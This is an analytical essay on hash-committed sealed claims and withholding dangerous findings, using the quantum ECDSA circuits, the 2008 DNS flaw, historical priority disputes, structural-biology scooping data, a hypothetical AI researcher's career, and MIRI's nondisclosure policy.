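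He used about 1.5% more qubits and roughly 10% fewer Toffoli gates. His code is public, and his circuits gave correct answers on 10,000 random inputs.

His main idea came from a paper that members of Google's group had published in October 2025 about a different quantum algorithm. To add two points, the computer must divide one 256-bit number by another modulo a prime. The usual method is a version of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly halves, swaps and subtracts numbers. The 2025 paper showed how to do this in two passes. The first pass records each decision as a few bits. The second replays them on another number, and replaying them multiplies or divides that number without a separate step. The computer needs fewer qubits because it does not have to hold the working numbers for both passes at once.

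Craig Gidney, who devised Google's improvement, confirmed on the day of Schrottenloher's release that the key ideas were the same. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admits that the group knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers. The group had not expected the secret to last the year.

The announcement itself supplied more clues. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their proof revealed two features of the design, which they considered unsurprising. It used a classical reversible circuit and processed the secret number in blocks, a technique called windowed arithmetic. Google also gave a more revealing figure, saying that its circuits needed about 4.5 qubits for each bit of the numbers involved. In Schrottenloher's design, the record of decisions takes about 2.36 qubits per bit and the two numbers in the second pass take another two, for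 a total of 4.36 before smaller overheads. A rival with several possible designs could compare such totals with Google's figure to tell which design was closest.

Google's two versions also differ by 250 qubits, about enough to hold one 256-bit number. Schrottenloher explains that this much extra space lets the second pass do its arithmetic with fewer gates, and that his own two versions differ by the same choice. If Google had published only one version, or only the rounded limits of 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates, it would have given fewer hints and still delivered its warning.

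Google kept the credit for showing that the attack required fewer resources than people had thought, and Schrottenloher presents his work as matching Google's. Credit for the method is more divided. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) traces the two-pass idea to the 2025 paper but calls the version for point addition Schrottenloher's construction. Google had that version, or something close to it, first, but Schrottenloher gave other researchers a version they could use.

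Long and colleagues also show what can happen when rivals can test their attempts. They describe an open competition, launched in late May 2026, to design a more efficient circuit for the same step. More than 100 participants competed with the help of AI agents. The judging program tested each circuit the same way as Google's, so an agent could change a circuit, get a score and try again without waiting for an expert. The score is the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July, the best entry scored half as much as Google's.

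The competition set an easier task than the real attack, because one of the two points was an ordinary known number. A version adapted to the attack needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, still below Google's figures, although the two groups count resources somewhat differently. The participants could also read Schrottenloher's paper from June onward, so their result is not a second independent rediscovery. They were not all outsiders either, because Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and Google's. Claimants who publish a proof still face a dilemma, because outsiders need the checking program to find mistakes like those that let Trail of Bits forge a proof, but rivals can use it to improve their own designs.

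### Gidney's case for open publication

Gidney now thinks the group should have published the circuits. He gives three reasons why proofs of this kind will fail to protect such secrets.

1. They attract attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks that publicity could multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. He says that the competition was a direct consequence of Google's paper.
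2. Sometimes knowing that a solution exists is enough to find it. He cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
3. They identify the person who knows the secret. If large quantum computers already existed, a criminal or a government could use violence to extract the method from its owner.

The first two reasons suggest that the secret will not last long, but they do not show that withholding is worse than publishing. Open publication would have given attackers the circuits in March instead of June. It would also have attracted attention, since much of the interest came from the warning about Bitcoin. The threat of coercion, however, is a real disadvantage of withholding, because nobody needs to coerce a researcher whose method is already public.

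Coercion is also the hardest threat to remove for a chemist with a poison recipe. Splitting the key among five holders protects the file, but she still remembers the recipe. She could publish the hash and the topic anonymously and keep her name inside the sealed document. Nobody would know whom to threaten, but she would get no credit until she revealed the document.

Google defends withholding its method by analogy with software flaws. People who find a flaw usually wait longer to publish the details when it is difficult to fix, and replacing the cryptography in a currency that nobody controls is very difficult. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to do the same, publishing the resources an attack would need but not the method.

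The two months of secrecy probably protected hardly anyone. No quantum computer could run the circuits in March or in June. Google aims to finish replacing its own vulnerable cryptography by 2029, and two months is about 4% of the time from the announcement to the end of that year. Secrecy would prevent a theft only if it lasted until somebody built a large enough machine, and an organisation able to build one could surely also hire someone to repeat Schrottenloher's work.

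Google could still defend withholding the circuits by arguing that it could release them later but could never take them back. That is a good reason to delay when a finding might be more dangerous than it looks, but it is weaker here because the group expected to lose the secret within months. Gidney's conclusion seems right for quantum circuits, which defenders need to understand and attackers cannot yet run. It does not apply to a poison that anyone with a laboratory could make today, because even two months might matter if a health agency used them to stock an antidote.

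### Whether the announcement caused the rediscovery

A similar interval in AI lasted about four months. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company published test scores and said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but it withheld the details of the training and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores on several mathematics and programming tests, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

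Neither interval proves that rivals learned what to look for from the announcements. They might have found the same results at about the same time even if OpenAI and Google had said nothing. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. It showed an early version of its reasoning model that November, so the work may have been under way before the o1 announcement. OpenAI has not published o1's training method, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek rediscovered it or reached similar scores another way.

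Schrottenloher was also working on the problem before Google's announcement. He had co-written an earlier design for the same attack, which Babbush and colleagues cite as needing only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. The two-pass idea had been public since October. However, he designed his preprint to match Google's numbers and adopted Google's block size. The announcement probably gave him a target, but he might have reached a similar design without it.

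Estimating the effect requires knowing how often such results appear without an announcement. Suppose somebody would have matched the circuits after two years on average, with the same chance in every month. The chance of a match within two months would then be 1 − e^(−2/24), or about 8%, and Schrottenloher's speed would be fairly good evidence that the announcement helped him. If the average were six months, the chance would be 1 − e^(−2/6), or about 28%, and his speed would be much weaker evidence. Nobody knows the true average. The known cases are also a biased sample, because people write about secrets that rivals uncovered and rarely hear about those that lasted.

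### The DNS flaw of 2008

An older case leaves less doubt about cause, because the man who guessed the secret said he was responding to the announcement. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.net into the numeric addresses that computers use. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) explains how the flaw worked. A server looking up a name accepts the first reply that carries the right identification number, one of 65,536. An attacker could make the server look up a series of invented names, each giving him another chance to guess the number. When he guessed correctly, his reply could redirect the whole domain to his own computer. In Kaminsky's tests this took less than ten seconds.

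Software companies released a fix together on 8 July. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, they chose one that would disguise the flaw, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days. He planned to give the details at a conference on 6 August. CircleID's *DNS flaw leaked prior to set date* quotes him as saying he announced the flaw early to press companies to install the fix while keeping the details from criminals.

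The secret lasted thirteen days. On 21 July a researcher using the name Halvar Flake posted a guess. Flake (2008), in *DNS Speculation*, says that he had almost no experience with such systems and had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text. The same day, natron (2008), in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, reported that the guess was close but incomplete. The security firm Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed in advance, then published the missing details on its blog. It soon removed the post, but copies had already spread. Attack code was circulating by 24 July, according to Prince (2008), in *Researcher Urges Prompt Patch to Fix DNS Flaw*.

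The fix made servers send each query from a random port, so that an attacker had to guess a second number. Anyone who examined the fix could therefore see that the flaw involved guessing. Redmond Channel Partner's *DNS May Be Patched but Danger Still Lurks* (2008) reports that people were working out the first details within two days.

Flake argued that the ban on speculation gave defenders a false sense of security. He reckoned that if an average researcher would need N days to find the flaw, a clever criminal with money at stake might need only N/4. When researchers keep their guesses to themselves, nobody learns how large N is, and administrators may assume they have the full 30 days. This is a good argument against relying on the delay, but each day of secrecy still gave administrators time to protect more servers, because they could install the fix from the first day. Thirteen days probably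 helped them more than two months helped bitcoin owners, who had no comparable fix to install.

Kaminsky received credit well before he disclosed the details. Two days before the leak, Thomas Ptacek of Matasano complained on a mailing list about the "massive wave of press" Kaminsky had gained ahead of his talk (Ptacek 2008, in *Re: Speculation*). In August, Schneier on Security's *The DNS Vulnerability* (2008) added a note that somebody else had discovered the flaw first, but people still call it the Kaminsky flaw. Kaminsky's announcement was believable because major software companies had released a fix for the flaw the same day.

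### Announcing a flaw before its details

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has made early announcements routine. Willis (2025) introduced the policy as a trial on 29 July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to the company or project responsible for the software, the team publishes the recipient's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date its 90-day deadline expires. It withholds technical details and sample attack code until the deadline or, if a fix is released before then, until 30 days after the fix.

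Early notice is meant to help companies that build other people's software into their own products prepare for a fix, which they often take a long time to pass on to their customers. Anthropic's ledger, by contrast, shows only a hash and a date at first, so these companies learn nothing from it.

Google Project Zero (2019) argues that attackers gain little from hearing that a flaw exists, because all complex software has flaws. But the same kind of announcement can be revealing for quantum circuits, because many experts would not have expected a tenfold improvement in an attack they had studied for years.

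Many small announcements, however, can together reveal more than a single one does. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed 44 unfixed flaws still within their deadlines. Of these, 25 were in Apple's image codecs, the code that reads and writes picture files. An attacker learns almost nothing from one such entry, but from 25 he can infer that the team has found a productive place to search. When several reports concern the same product, Project Zero could make the pattern harder to see by naming only the company, but firms that depend on the product would then get a less useful warning.

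## Deciding between a sealed claim and a rival's publication

A rival may still find and publish a result, however little its announcement gives away. Suppose the chemist sealed her recipe in 2026 with a hash commitment, and another laboratory publishes the palladium catalyst in 2029. She then reveals her document, and it matches the dated hash. If the document names palladium and describes the reaction, she cannot have copied it from the 2029 paper. The match doesn't show that either she or the rival worked independently, and word of her result may have leaked to the rival.

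Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, explain that second finders may get so little credit because they cannot prove that they would have succeeded without reading the first paper. A dated sealed claim is valuable because it supplies that proof, ruling out copying. The chemist's colleagues must still decide whether the credit belongs to the person who found the catalyst first or to the person who told them about it.

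She also has to choose how much to open. The rival's paper has already published a recipe, so hers adds little danger unless it gives a better yield or includes steps the rival left out. If she hashed the whole document, she has to publish all of it or show it only to an examiner. If she committed to each page separately, as Gracia did with his topics, she can publish the page that names palladium and keep the procedure sealed. She has to make these separate commitments when she seals the claim, because a hash of the whole document cannot later verify one page on its own.

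### Arago's rule and Brewster's reply

The dispute over Neptune produced clear statements of both views on who deserves credit. Adams gave his estimate of the planet's position to James Challis, director of the Cambridge Observatory, in mid-September 1845, and called unannounced at the Greenwich observatory around 21 October, according to DIO's *A Neptune Discovery Chronology*. Le Verrier presented his estimate to the Academy of Sciences in Paris on 1 June 1846, about seven months later. The two positions differed by only one degree, as the mathematics history site MacTutor notes. On 23 September, Johann Galle in Berlin searched where Le Verrier had told him to look. He and a colleague found the planet in less than an hour, according to the American Physical Society.

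British astronomers publicised Adams's work only after this success. The Astronomer Royal, George Airy, wrote to Le Verrier on 14 October that he had known of the English research before he heard of Le Verrier's, but that Le Verrier was undoubtedly the real predictor of the planet's position. François Arago, a permanent secretary of the Academy, read the letter to its members and then rejected Adams's claim completely.

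Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes Arago's argument from the Academy's proceedings. Arago held that the only rational and just way to write the history of science was to rely exclusively on publications whose dates were certain. He concluded that historians of the discovery should not make even "the slightest allusion" to Adams, because Adams had not printed a single line or communicated his research to any learned society.

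Biot, like Arago, gave the credit to Le Verrier, but he did not remove Adams from the history as Arago did. *From ciphers to confidentiality* quotes him conceding that Adams had been the first to deserve the laurel, but that another man had carried it off "before you had the courage to seize it". A historian who accepts Biot's version can still write that Adams made the prediction first.

A sealed packet meets only half of Arago's standard, because it has a certain date but is unpublished. On a strict reading, it would count for nothing until its author opened it. That reading is open to some doubt, because Arago also complained that Adams had told no learned society, and a depositor does give a society something, though its members cannot read it.

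Brewster replied in 1847 that Arago and the Paris Academy were imposing a new law that no other academy had approved. He also thought the law was unfair to amateurs and people in the provinces, because the men who controlled the major journals were more likely to reject their work. Brewster held that the discoverer was whoever made the discovery first, and that Adams's claim would have been just as good if he had kept the prediction secret or left it "in the folds of a secret packet".

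Biagioli finds a double standard in Brewster's arguments. Brewster first argued that Adams's disclosures amounted to publication under patent law, then that it would not have mattered if Adams had told nobody. But under patent law, a prediction in a secret packet would be a trade secret. The criticism is fair, but Brewster's second argument doesn't depend on the first, because what Le Verrier published the following year has no bearing on whether Adams had the position in 1845.

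The Cambridge scholar William Whewell gave Le Verrier the glory for a more practical reason. Le Verrier had led astronomers to the planet by publishing the first prediction. Adams's prediction did not lead to the discovery. Challis searched a wide area of sky and recorded Neptune on 12 August 1846, in a zone where he had seen no such star on 30 July. He missed the planet because he did not compare the two nights' observations until after the news from Berlin.

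Whewell's reason fits the economic case for the priority rule, which rewards people for giving others something they can use. Arago's rule also has the advantage that anyone can check a printed date. The British held the evidence for Adams, and Le Verrier never had the chance to read all of it, according to Sky & Telescope's *Secret Documents Rewrite the Discovery of Neptune*. Crucial papers later disappeared from the Greenwich archive for decades and turned up in Chile in the late 1990s. An article from the American Institute of Physics reports that some scholars then tried to claim sole priority for Le Verrier, arguing that British scientific administrators had deliberately talked up Adams's part after the discovery. Scientific American says that historians had not disputed Adams's role until the mid-twentieth century.

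A sealed packet deposited in October 1845 would have settled what Adams predicted and when, but not how much credit he deserved. *Who Found the Planet?*, published in the humorous magazine Punch in 1846, made much the same point. It regretted that the original finder had not marked the planet with his initials or done something else to prove his right to it.

Arago wanted to call the planet "Le Verrier" and Challis proposed "Oceanus", but astronomers settled on Neptune. *The Naming of Neptune* (Kollerstrom, 2009) interprets Challis's proposal as a way of asserting Britain's share in the prediction. The Royal Society awarded its Copley Medal to Le Verrier in 1846 and to Adams in 1848, and Adams later became a professor at Cambridge. Adams did far better than Arago's rule would have allowed, but he had prominent witnesses and presented his calculations publicly within two months of the planet's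 discovery.

### Four claims that came to light late

The Academy was more generous to Charles Jackson, whose packet on ether it opened in January 1847, only three months after Arago's speech. The packet could not prove that Jackson had come before William Morton, because it reached Paris in December 1846 and Morton had demonstrated ether in a Boston operating theatre on 16 October. Jackson's case depended on his claim that he had noticed the effect earlier and advised Morton to use it. The Academy divided the discovery between them, giving Jackson 2,500 francs for his observations of ether's effects and Morton the same amount for introducing the method into surgery.

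Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, had operated on a patient under ether in March 1842, but he did not publish until 1849. He received no part of the Academy's award, although historians now generally accept his date.

The French poet and inventor Charles Cros had a stronger sealed claim than Jackson. On 30 April 1877 he deposited a sealed description of a machine that would record sound and play it back. A stylus would trace the vibrations on a blackened disc, photoengraving would turn the trace into a groove, and a second stylus would follow the groove and make a membrane vibrate. Thomas Edison began working on a similar idea that July. The Academy opened Cros's envelope at his request on 3 December, after reports of Edison's plans had appeared. Edison had a working phonograph within days of the opening.

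Cros could therefore prove that he had described the principle first, but he had not built the machine. Dividing the credit as the Academy did for ether would credit Cros with the first full description and Edison with the first working phonograph. The public mostly honoured Edison for the machine. Cros was lucky that the Academy opened his envelope after seven months, since its present rules would have kept it sealed until April 1879.

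In February 1940, while serving in the French army, Wolfgang Doeblin sent the Academy a manuscript about Kolmogorov's equation, which describes the probable positions of a particle in random motion. He killed himself that June as German troops approached, so he had no chance to argue his case. In Japan, Kiyosi Itô independently developed a theory of random processes, beginning with a paper in 1942. The theory included a rule for calculating how a function of a randomly changing quantity changes with time. When the Academy opened Doeblin's envelope in 2000, mathematicians found that he had derived a version of that rule by a different method.

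Pour la Science reports that Doeblin's peers then recognised him as a precursor and gave him the honours he deserved. He was already well known among probability specialists for his published papers, which helps explain the interest in the envelope. By 2000, however, mathematicians had been building on Itô's work for half a century. They could correct the history, but Doeblin's manuscript had contributed nothing to the subject in that time.

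Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, made secrecy a condition of employment. James Ellis showed there in 1970 that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published the idea in 1976, with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which was essentially the same as Cocks's method.

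GCHQ disclosed its employees' work in December 1997, less than a month after Ellis died. Historians have generally accepted the dates in the agency's own documents, although no outside custodian could confirm them. Cocks's work predated RSA by more than three years, but cryptographers had used the name RSA for twenty years and had no reason to change it.

| Discovery | Who had it first, on the evidence now available | Name in use | Rewards during the discoverers' lives |
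|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune's position | Adams by about seven months, though historians dispute his share | Neptune | Copley Medals and senior posts for both |
| Ether in surgery | Long in 1842; Morton gave the famous demonstration in 1846 | Nobody's | Equal prizes for Jackson and Morton; none for Long |
| Recorded sound | Cros for the description, Edison for the machine | Edison's phonograph | A patent, money and fame for Edison; little for Cros |
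| The rule for random processes | Doeblin in 1940, Itô from 1942 | Itô's formula, sometimes Itô–Doeblin | Major prizes for Itô; nothing for this work for Doeblin |
| Public-key cryptography | Ellis, Cocks and Williamson, 1970–74 | Diffie–Hellman and RSA | Turing Awards for the five who published; no public credit for Ellis; late honours for Cocks and Williamson |

Late evidence corrected the history in several of these cases, but it seldom changed the name attached to the discovery. It brought rewards only to people who were still alive and could be linked to a result that others already valued. Famous disputes are a poor guide to what usually happens, because people rarely write about researchers who reach a result second and publish it without a dispute.

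### What second place costs

Hill and Stein measured how much researchers typically lose by coming second in structural biology, the field that works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most journals require authors to deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The bank keeps it confidential until the paper appears or, if no paper appears, for one year. Editors and referees see only a receipt. Each deposit is in effect a sealed claim with an independent timestamp, although the bank exists to make scientists share their data.

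The study looked for races in which at least two teams had deposited the same or a very similar protein before any of their structures became public. The team whose structure came out first counted as the winner, whatever the order of deposit. The losers had finished their work before they could read the winner's, so they would probably have published first if the winner had not existed. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the projects in their data.

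In one race, a team in Leiden collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure one week earlier and released it two months earlier. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden paper described an essentially identical arrangement of the same two proteins but appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

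The two groups of teams were not perfectly matched. About 28% of the winners came from universities ranked in the top 50, compared with 22% of the losers. Hill and Stein adjusted for this and other differences, and the results hardly changed.

| Outcome | Winners | Effect of losing the race |
|---|---|---|
| Published a paper | 88% | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32% | 6.2 percentage points lower |
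| Citations within five years | 28.8 | 21% fewer |
| Among the most-cited tenth of papers | 14.9% | 3.6 percentage points lower |

For every 100 citations the winner receives, the loser receives about 79, or 44% of the pair's total, whereas a winner-take-all rule would give it none. Most of this gap is due to which journals publish the papers, since it fell to about 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal. Leading journals rarely accepted a losing paper unless it was already under review when the rival's structure came out.

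Losing also affected the scientists' later work. Over the next five years, their other papers received 20% fewer citations than those of the winners, and for novices the difference was 34%. Novices who lost were also about 12% less likely to publish anything else in the life sciences during that time.

Reputation could outweigh priority. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it received 65% of their combined citations, but when the little-known laboratory won, it received only 46%.

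Scientists overestimate the harm of publishing second. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents predicted that a paper beaten to publication would receive 59% fewer citations. A scientist who seals a result for fear of losing a race may therefore be overestimating the danger, at least if she could publish soon anyway.

### The expected credit from a sealed claim

A simple model shows what a researcher gives up by waiting. Suppose she is the only person with the result today, and the chance that she is still alone halves every year. After three years it is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. If nobody else has published by then, she opens her claim and receives full credit, which counts as 1. Otherwise she opens second and receives a share c. Her expected credit is

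E = 1/8 + 7/8 × c

The general formula after t years is E = 2⁻ᵗ + (1 − 2⁻ᵗ) × c. The table shows E for several values of c, as a percentage of the credit she would have received by publishing at once.

| Share left to the second claimant (c) | Open after 1 year | Open after 3 years | Open after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the winner takes everything | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 21% | 10% |
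| 0.25 | 63% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.35: a little-known team beaten by a well-known one | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| 0.44: the average share in structural biology | 72% | 51% | 44% |
| 0.54: a well-known team beaten by a little-known one | 77% | 60% | 54% |

The longer a researcher waits, the more her expected credit depends on c, the share she would get for coming second, because someone else will almost certainly have published. After ten years, a researcher who would get nothing for second place should expect about a thousandth of full credit. One who would get 44% for second place would lose little more by waiting ten years than by waiting five.

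Using 0.44 assumes that the two papers divide a fixed amount of credit. If the second paper attracts its own citations without taking any from the first, it is better to compare its count with the winner's, which gives c = 0.79 and E of about 82% after three years. That is very optimistic for a sealed claim. Even 0.44 is probably too high, because about 85% of the beaten projects behind that figure led to a complete paper, which readers could cite for its data or as confirmation of the first. An opened hash commitment may give readers only an old document about something they already know.

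The beaten teams also published quickly, on average about four months after the winner. Papers released within a month of each other were cited equally often, but an eight-month delay cut the loser's citations by about half. That would leave the loser with a third of the pair's total, and reduce expected credit after three years to 42%. A sealed claimant who opens her claim years after her rival publishes can expect even less credit. She can limit the damage by writing a full paper in advance and submitting it as soon as the rival's appears, if the danger has passed by then.

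Other teams in the study had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. They took more than two years on average to release their own, yet received only 28% fewer citations than the winners. But they had used the time to add more proteins and study how the proteins worked, and those who kept going were probably more determined than those who gave up. A claimant cannot improve a sealed document this way, though she could write a new paper that goes beyond it and use the seal only to show that she started first.

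Unlike most losers in the study, a sealed claimant may be able to prove that she was years ahead. A community that followed Brewster would therefore give her more than 44% of the credit, and perhaps most of it. But the cases of Doeblin and the GCHQ cryptographers show that even a clear lead may bring little credit once others have built on the published version.

The rate of rediscovery is also an assumption. If the chance of being alone halved every five years, it would still be 66% after three years, and the expected credit would be 69% even with c at 0.10. A researcher in a quiet field can therefore reasonably wait much longer than one in a crowded field. But she cannot be sure how crowded her field is, because her rivals may have sealed their results too.

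## Whether sealed claims can protect an AI researcher's career

In these calculations, a researcher receives most of the credit only when the claim is unsealed. A researcher who applies for a job before then needs evidence that a hiring committee can use without seeing the result.

Suppose that in January 2027 Ruth, a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning, finds a way to retrain a small, freely available language model so that it breaks into computer systems about as well as a model a hundred times its size. Anyone with a few thousand dollars could do it in a weekend, and nobody has a defence. She keeps the method to herself. In January 2028 she applies for a permanent university post, which she gets. A rival publishes the same method in January 2030, and in January 2032 the university decides whether to promote her.

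The people who judge Ruth want to know different things. An employer mostly wants to know whether she will do more good work, and can also interview her and read her other papers. A funder wants to know much the same about one project. A promotion committee wants to know what she has contributed, which it usually judges from letters, journal names and citations. Her secret is most useful to the employer, because it is evidence of ability even if nobody else ever uses it. It helps least with the promotion committee, because ability is not the same as contribution.

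### A register of dangerous ideas

A researcher who fears that her discovery will be misused may lose the credit for it, because she has no way to register it without publishing it in full. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and universities, lists this among the problems that AI research has to solve. It suggests that she publish a hash of her paper and release the paper itself when it is safe to do so.

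*Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, a question on the internet forum LessWrong, asks for a public register of secret ideas. The poster had noticed that many people on the forum claim to know how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) but consider their ideas too dangerous to publish. They could register the ideas in encrypted form and reveal them once events had proved them right, so that readers would know whose judgement to trust.

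Most replies recommended an ordinary hash commitment, with the original kept on paper or in a password manager. One commenter proposed publishing a plain description beside each hash so that readers could count how many predictions a person had sealed on the same topic. This was meant to discourage people from sealing many predictions and revealing only the right one. The person who asked the question still wanted a website that would do it all in one click.

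Such a register would mainly reward foresight. Writing down an idea for AGI takes an afternoon, but finding out whether it works may take years and a great deal of computing. Ruth has run her method and measured the result, but her entry would look the same as one from somebody who had only imagined the method. Suppose 5% of the applicants who tell a committee about a hidden breakthrough really have one. All of them can easily post a hash, so a committee that sees one should still put the chance that the applicant has a breakthrough at 5%.

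*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposes a private repository that would help Ruth more in 2030. Researchers with a possibly dangerous finding would write the paper as usual, timestamp it, encrypt it and attach a short "security statement" explaining why they held it back. The paper would stay in the repository until another team published the same or a sufficiently similar finding, when both the paper and the statement would be released. If no one did so within a set time, the researchers could choose to publish anyway. Economists already have a registry where they can timestamp an experiment's plan and keep parts of it hidden until the study is over.

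With this arrangement Ruth would have a complete article ready on the day the rival published, which would help her more than an old hash. Wasil and colleagues admit that the two papers would probably share the citations, and that somebody would have to decide when a finding is "sufficiently similar". They suggest the scientist, her team or a review board. Ruth should not decide this herself, because she gains if the findings are judged similar. If the rival's method were half as effective and worked differently, that judgment would give her part of the credit for his discovery and release a more dangerous recipe. The repository would also not help her in 2028, because a committee would have no paper to read.

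### Experts who have read the secret

To be believed in 2028, Ruth needs people who have seen the method and can vouch for it. Partnership on AI proposes a pool of advisers, including technology specialists, security experts, ethicists and science-fiction writers, all under non-disclosure agreements. A researcher who followed their advice on how to release her work might receive a certificate. The certificate would show that she had behaved responsibly, but not whether the work is good, which a hiring committee also needs to know.

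Suppose Ruth shows the method to a machine-learning expert, who chooses a model Ruth has not seen and watches her retrain it. The expert might confirm 80% of real breakthroughs and mistakenly confirm 5% of the others. Of a hundred applicants, the expert would confirm four of the five who have a breakthrough and about five of the 95 who do not. A committee that reads the expert's letter should therefore put the chance that Ruth's claim is real at about 46%. If a second expert, working independently, also confirms it, the chance rises to about 93%. It hardly rises if the second expert is a friend of the first and relies on the first expert's tests.

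Every expert who reviews the method could leak it. Wasil and colleagues imagine employees who each have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. If a hundred of them know it, the chance of a leak is about 39%, not the 60% that Wasil and colleagues give, which is the chance that nobody leaks. With five hundred, the chance of a leak rises to 92%. At the same rate, the chance of a leak from Ruth's two experts would be 1%. If she applied for ten posts and each university insisted on two experts of its own, twenty people would know, and the chance would be nearly 10%. She therefore needs one review that every committee will accept.

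Acceptance by a well-known conference would count as such a review. Partnership on AI outlines a procedure in which authors submit a paper with a note saying they may want to delay publication and asking the reviewers for their opinion. If the conference accepts the paper, the authors can ask it to hold publication until a specified date, and withdraw the paper if it refuses. They then enter the paper in a log of accepted but delayed publications, which they can show to new and prospective employers.

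The log is the most practical of these ideas for a young researcher, because every employer in the field knows what acceptance by a leading conference means. But the conference would send Ruth's recipe to reviewers it had not vetted for security, some of whom might be working on the same problem. If the conference refused to delay publication, she could withdraw the paper, but the reviewers would already have read it. The procedure is better suited to a finding that will be safe to publish in a year than to one that may remain dangerous for ten years.

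### A certificate or a redacted paper

A custodian could choose the reviewers more carefully and issue a certificate that Ruth could show to anyone. The certificate would give the hash of her file, the date of deposit, the tests the reviewers ran and their opinion of the work. The biosecurity organisation IBBIS already holds withheld material and vets the people who ask for it, but judging the quality of research would be an additional task. The certificate would do little to persuade a hiring committee in 2028 if the custodian was new and the committee had never heard of it. Naming the reviewers would help, if they agreed.

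By 2032 the custodian would have more to report. If nine teams had borrowed Ruth's method to test defences against it, the certificate could include that number, which is the closest a secret result can get to a citation count. The experts' opinion would also date from before the rival's paper, so a committee would know that the rival's later fame had not influenced it.

Ruth could instead publish a redacted paper. It would report that a small model can learn in a weekend to break into computers and give its scores before and after retraining, but leave out how she did it. Partnership on AI lists the parts of a machine-learning project that authors can release separately, including the data, the code, the model and the underlying insight. But Ruth's insight is the dangerous part. A biologist can cut a gene sequence out of a paper and still explain what the toxin does. A training method may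 fit into one sentence, and if Ruth removes it, reviewers may object that the rest is only an advertisement.

If a conference accepts the paper anyway, it helps Ruth more in 2028 than the other three devices would, because people can read and cite it. But rivals also learn from it that the method exists. Gidney thinks that is sometimes enough for them to find it, so the rival's paper might appear in 2028 instead of 2030. After that, authors would probably cite the rival for the method and Ruth for the warning.

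| What Ruth has | January 2028, when she applies for a post | January 2032, two years after the rival's paper |
|---|---|---|
| A hash | A date, but no reason to believe her | Proof that she did not copy the rival, once she releases the file |
| A confidential expert review | Good evidence, for committees that trust the experts | An opinion formed before the rival's paper, if the experts kept a record |
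| A custodian's certificate | One document that every committee can use, if they trust the custodian | The same document, with a count of the teams that used the method |
| A redacted paper | A publication, if a conference accepts it | Citations for the warning, but few for the method |

Ruth can combine the certificate with the redacted paper, since the certificate answers the complaint that nobody can check the paper. With both, it seems she could get a post in 2028. Promotion in 2032 would be harder, because other candidates would by then have five years of work that colleagues had used, and Ruth would be asking for credit for work that almost nobody could use.

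### MIRI's unpublished research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies how to make powerful AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has tried keeping most of its results private. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

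MIRI was partly worried that its ideas might help people build more powerful AI without making it safer. It illustrated this by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. This makes calculations safer but no faster, and an alignment idea of this kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers used it to develop machine learning that can. MIRI thought it very hard to predict which new ideas would turn out like probability theory, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

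The institute also gave reasons that had little to do with danger. Its researchers reported that they could think more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where they did not have to consider an idea's consequences before having it. The institute wanted to spend its time on research instead of explaining half-finished thoughts to outsiders. Sealing results would not have helped with this, because someone has to write a result down clearly before sealing it, and that writing was part of what MIRI wanted to avoid.

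MIRI expected its nondisclosure policy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get outside feedback, and raise money from donors who could no longer see whether the work deserved support. It also expected to help other researchers less and to spend effort on keeping secrets. It thought it could offset some of the trouble with recruitment but would probably bear most of the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy until money became less of a constraint. MIRI's list of drawbacks does not include what its researchers would show to their next employer.

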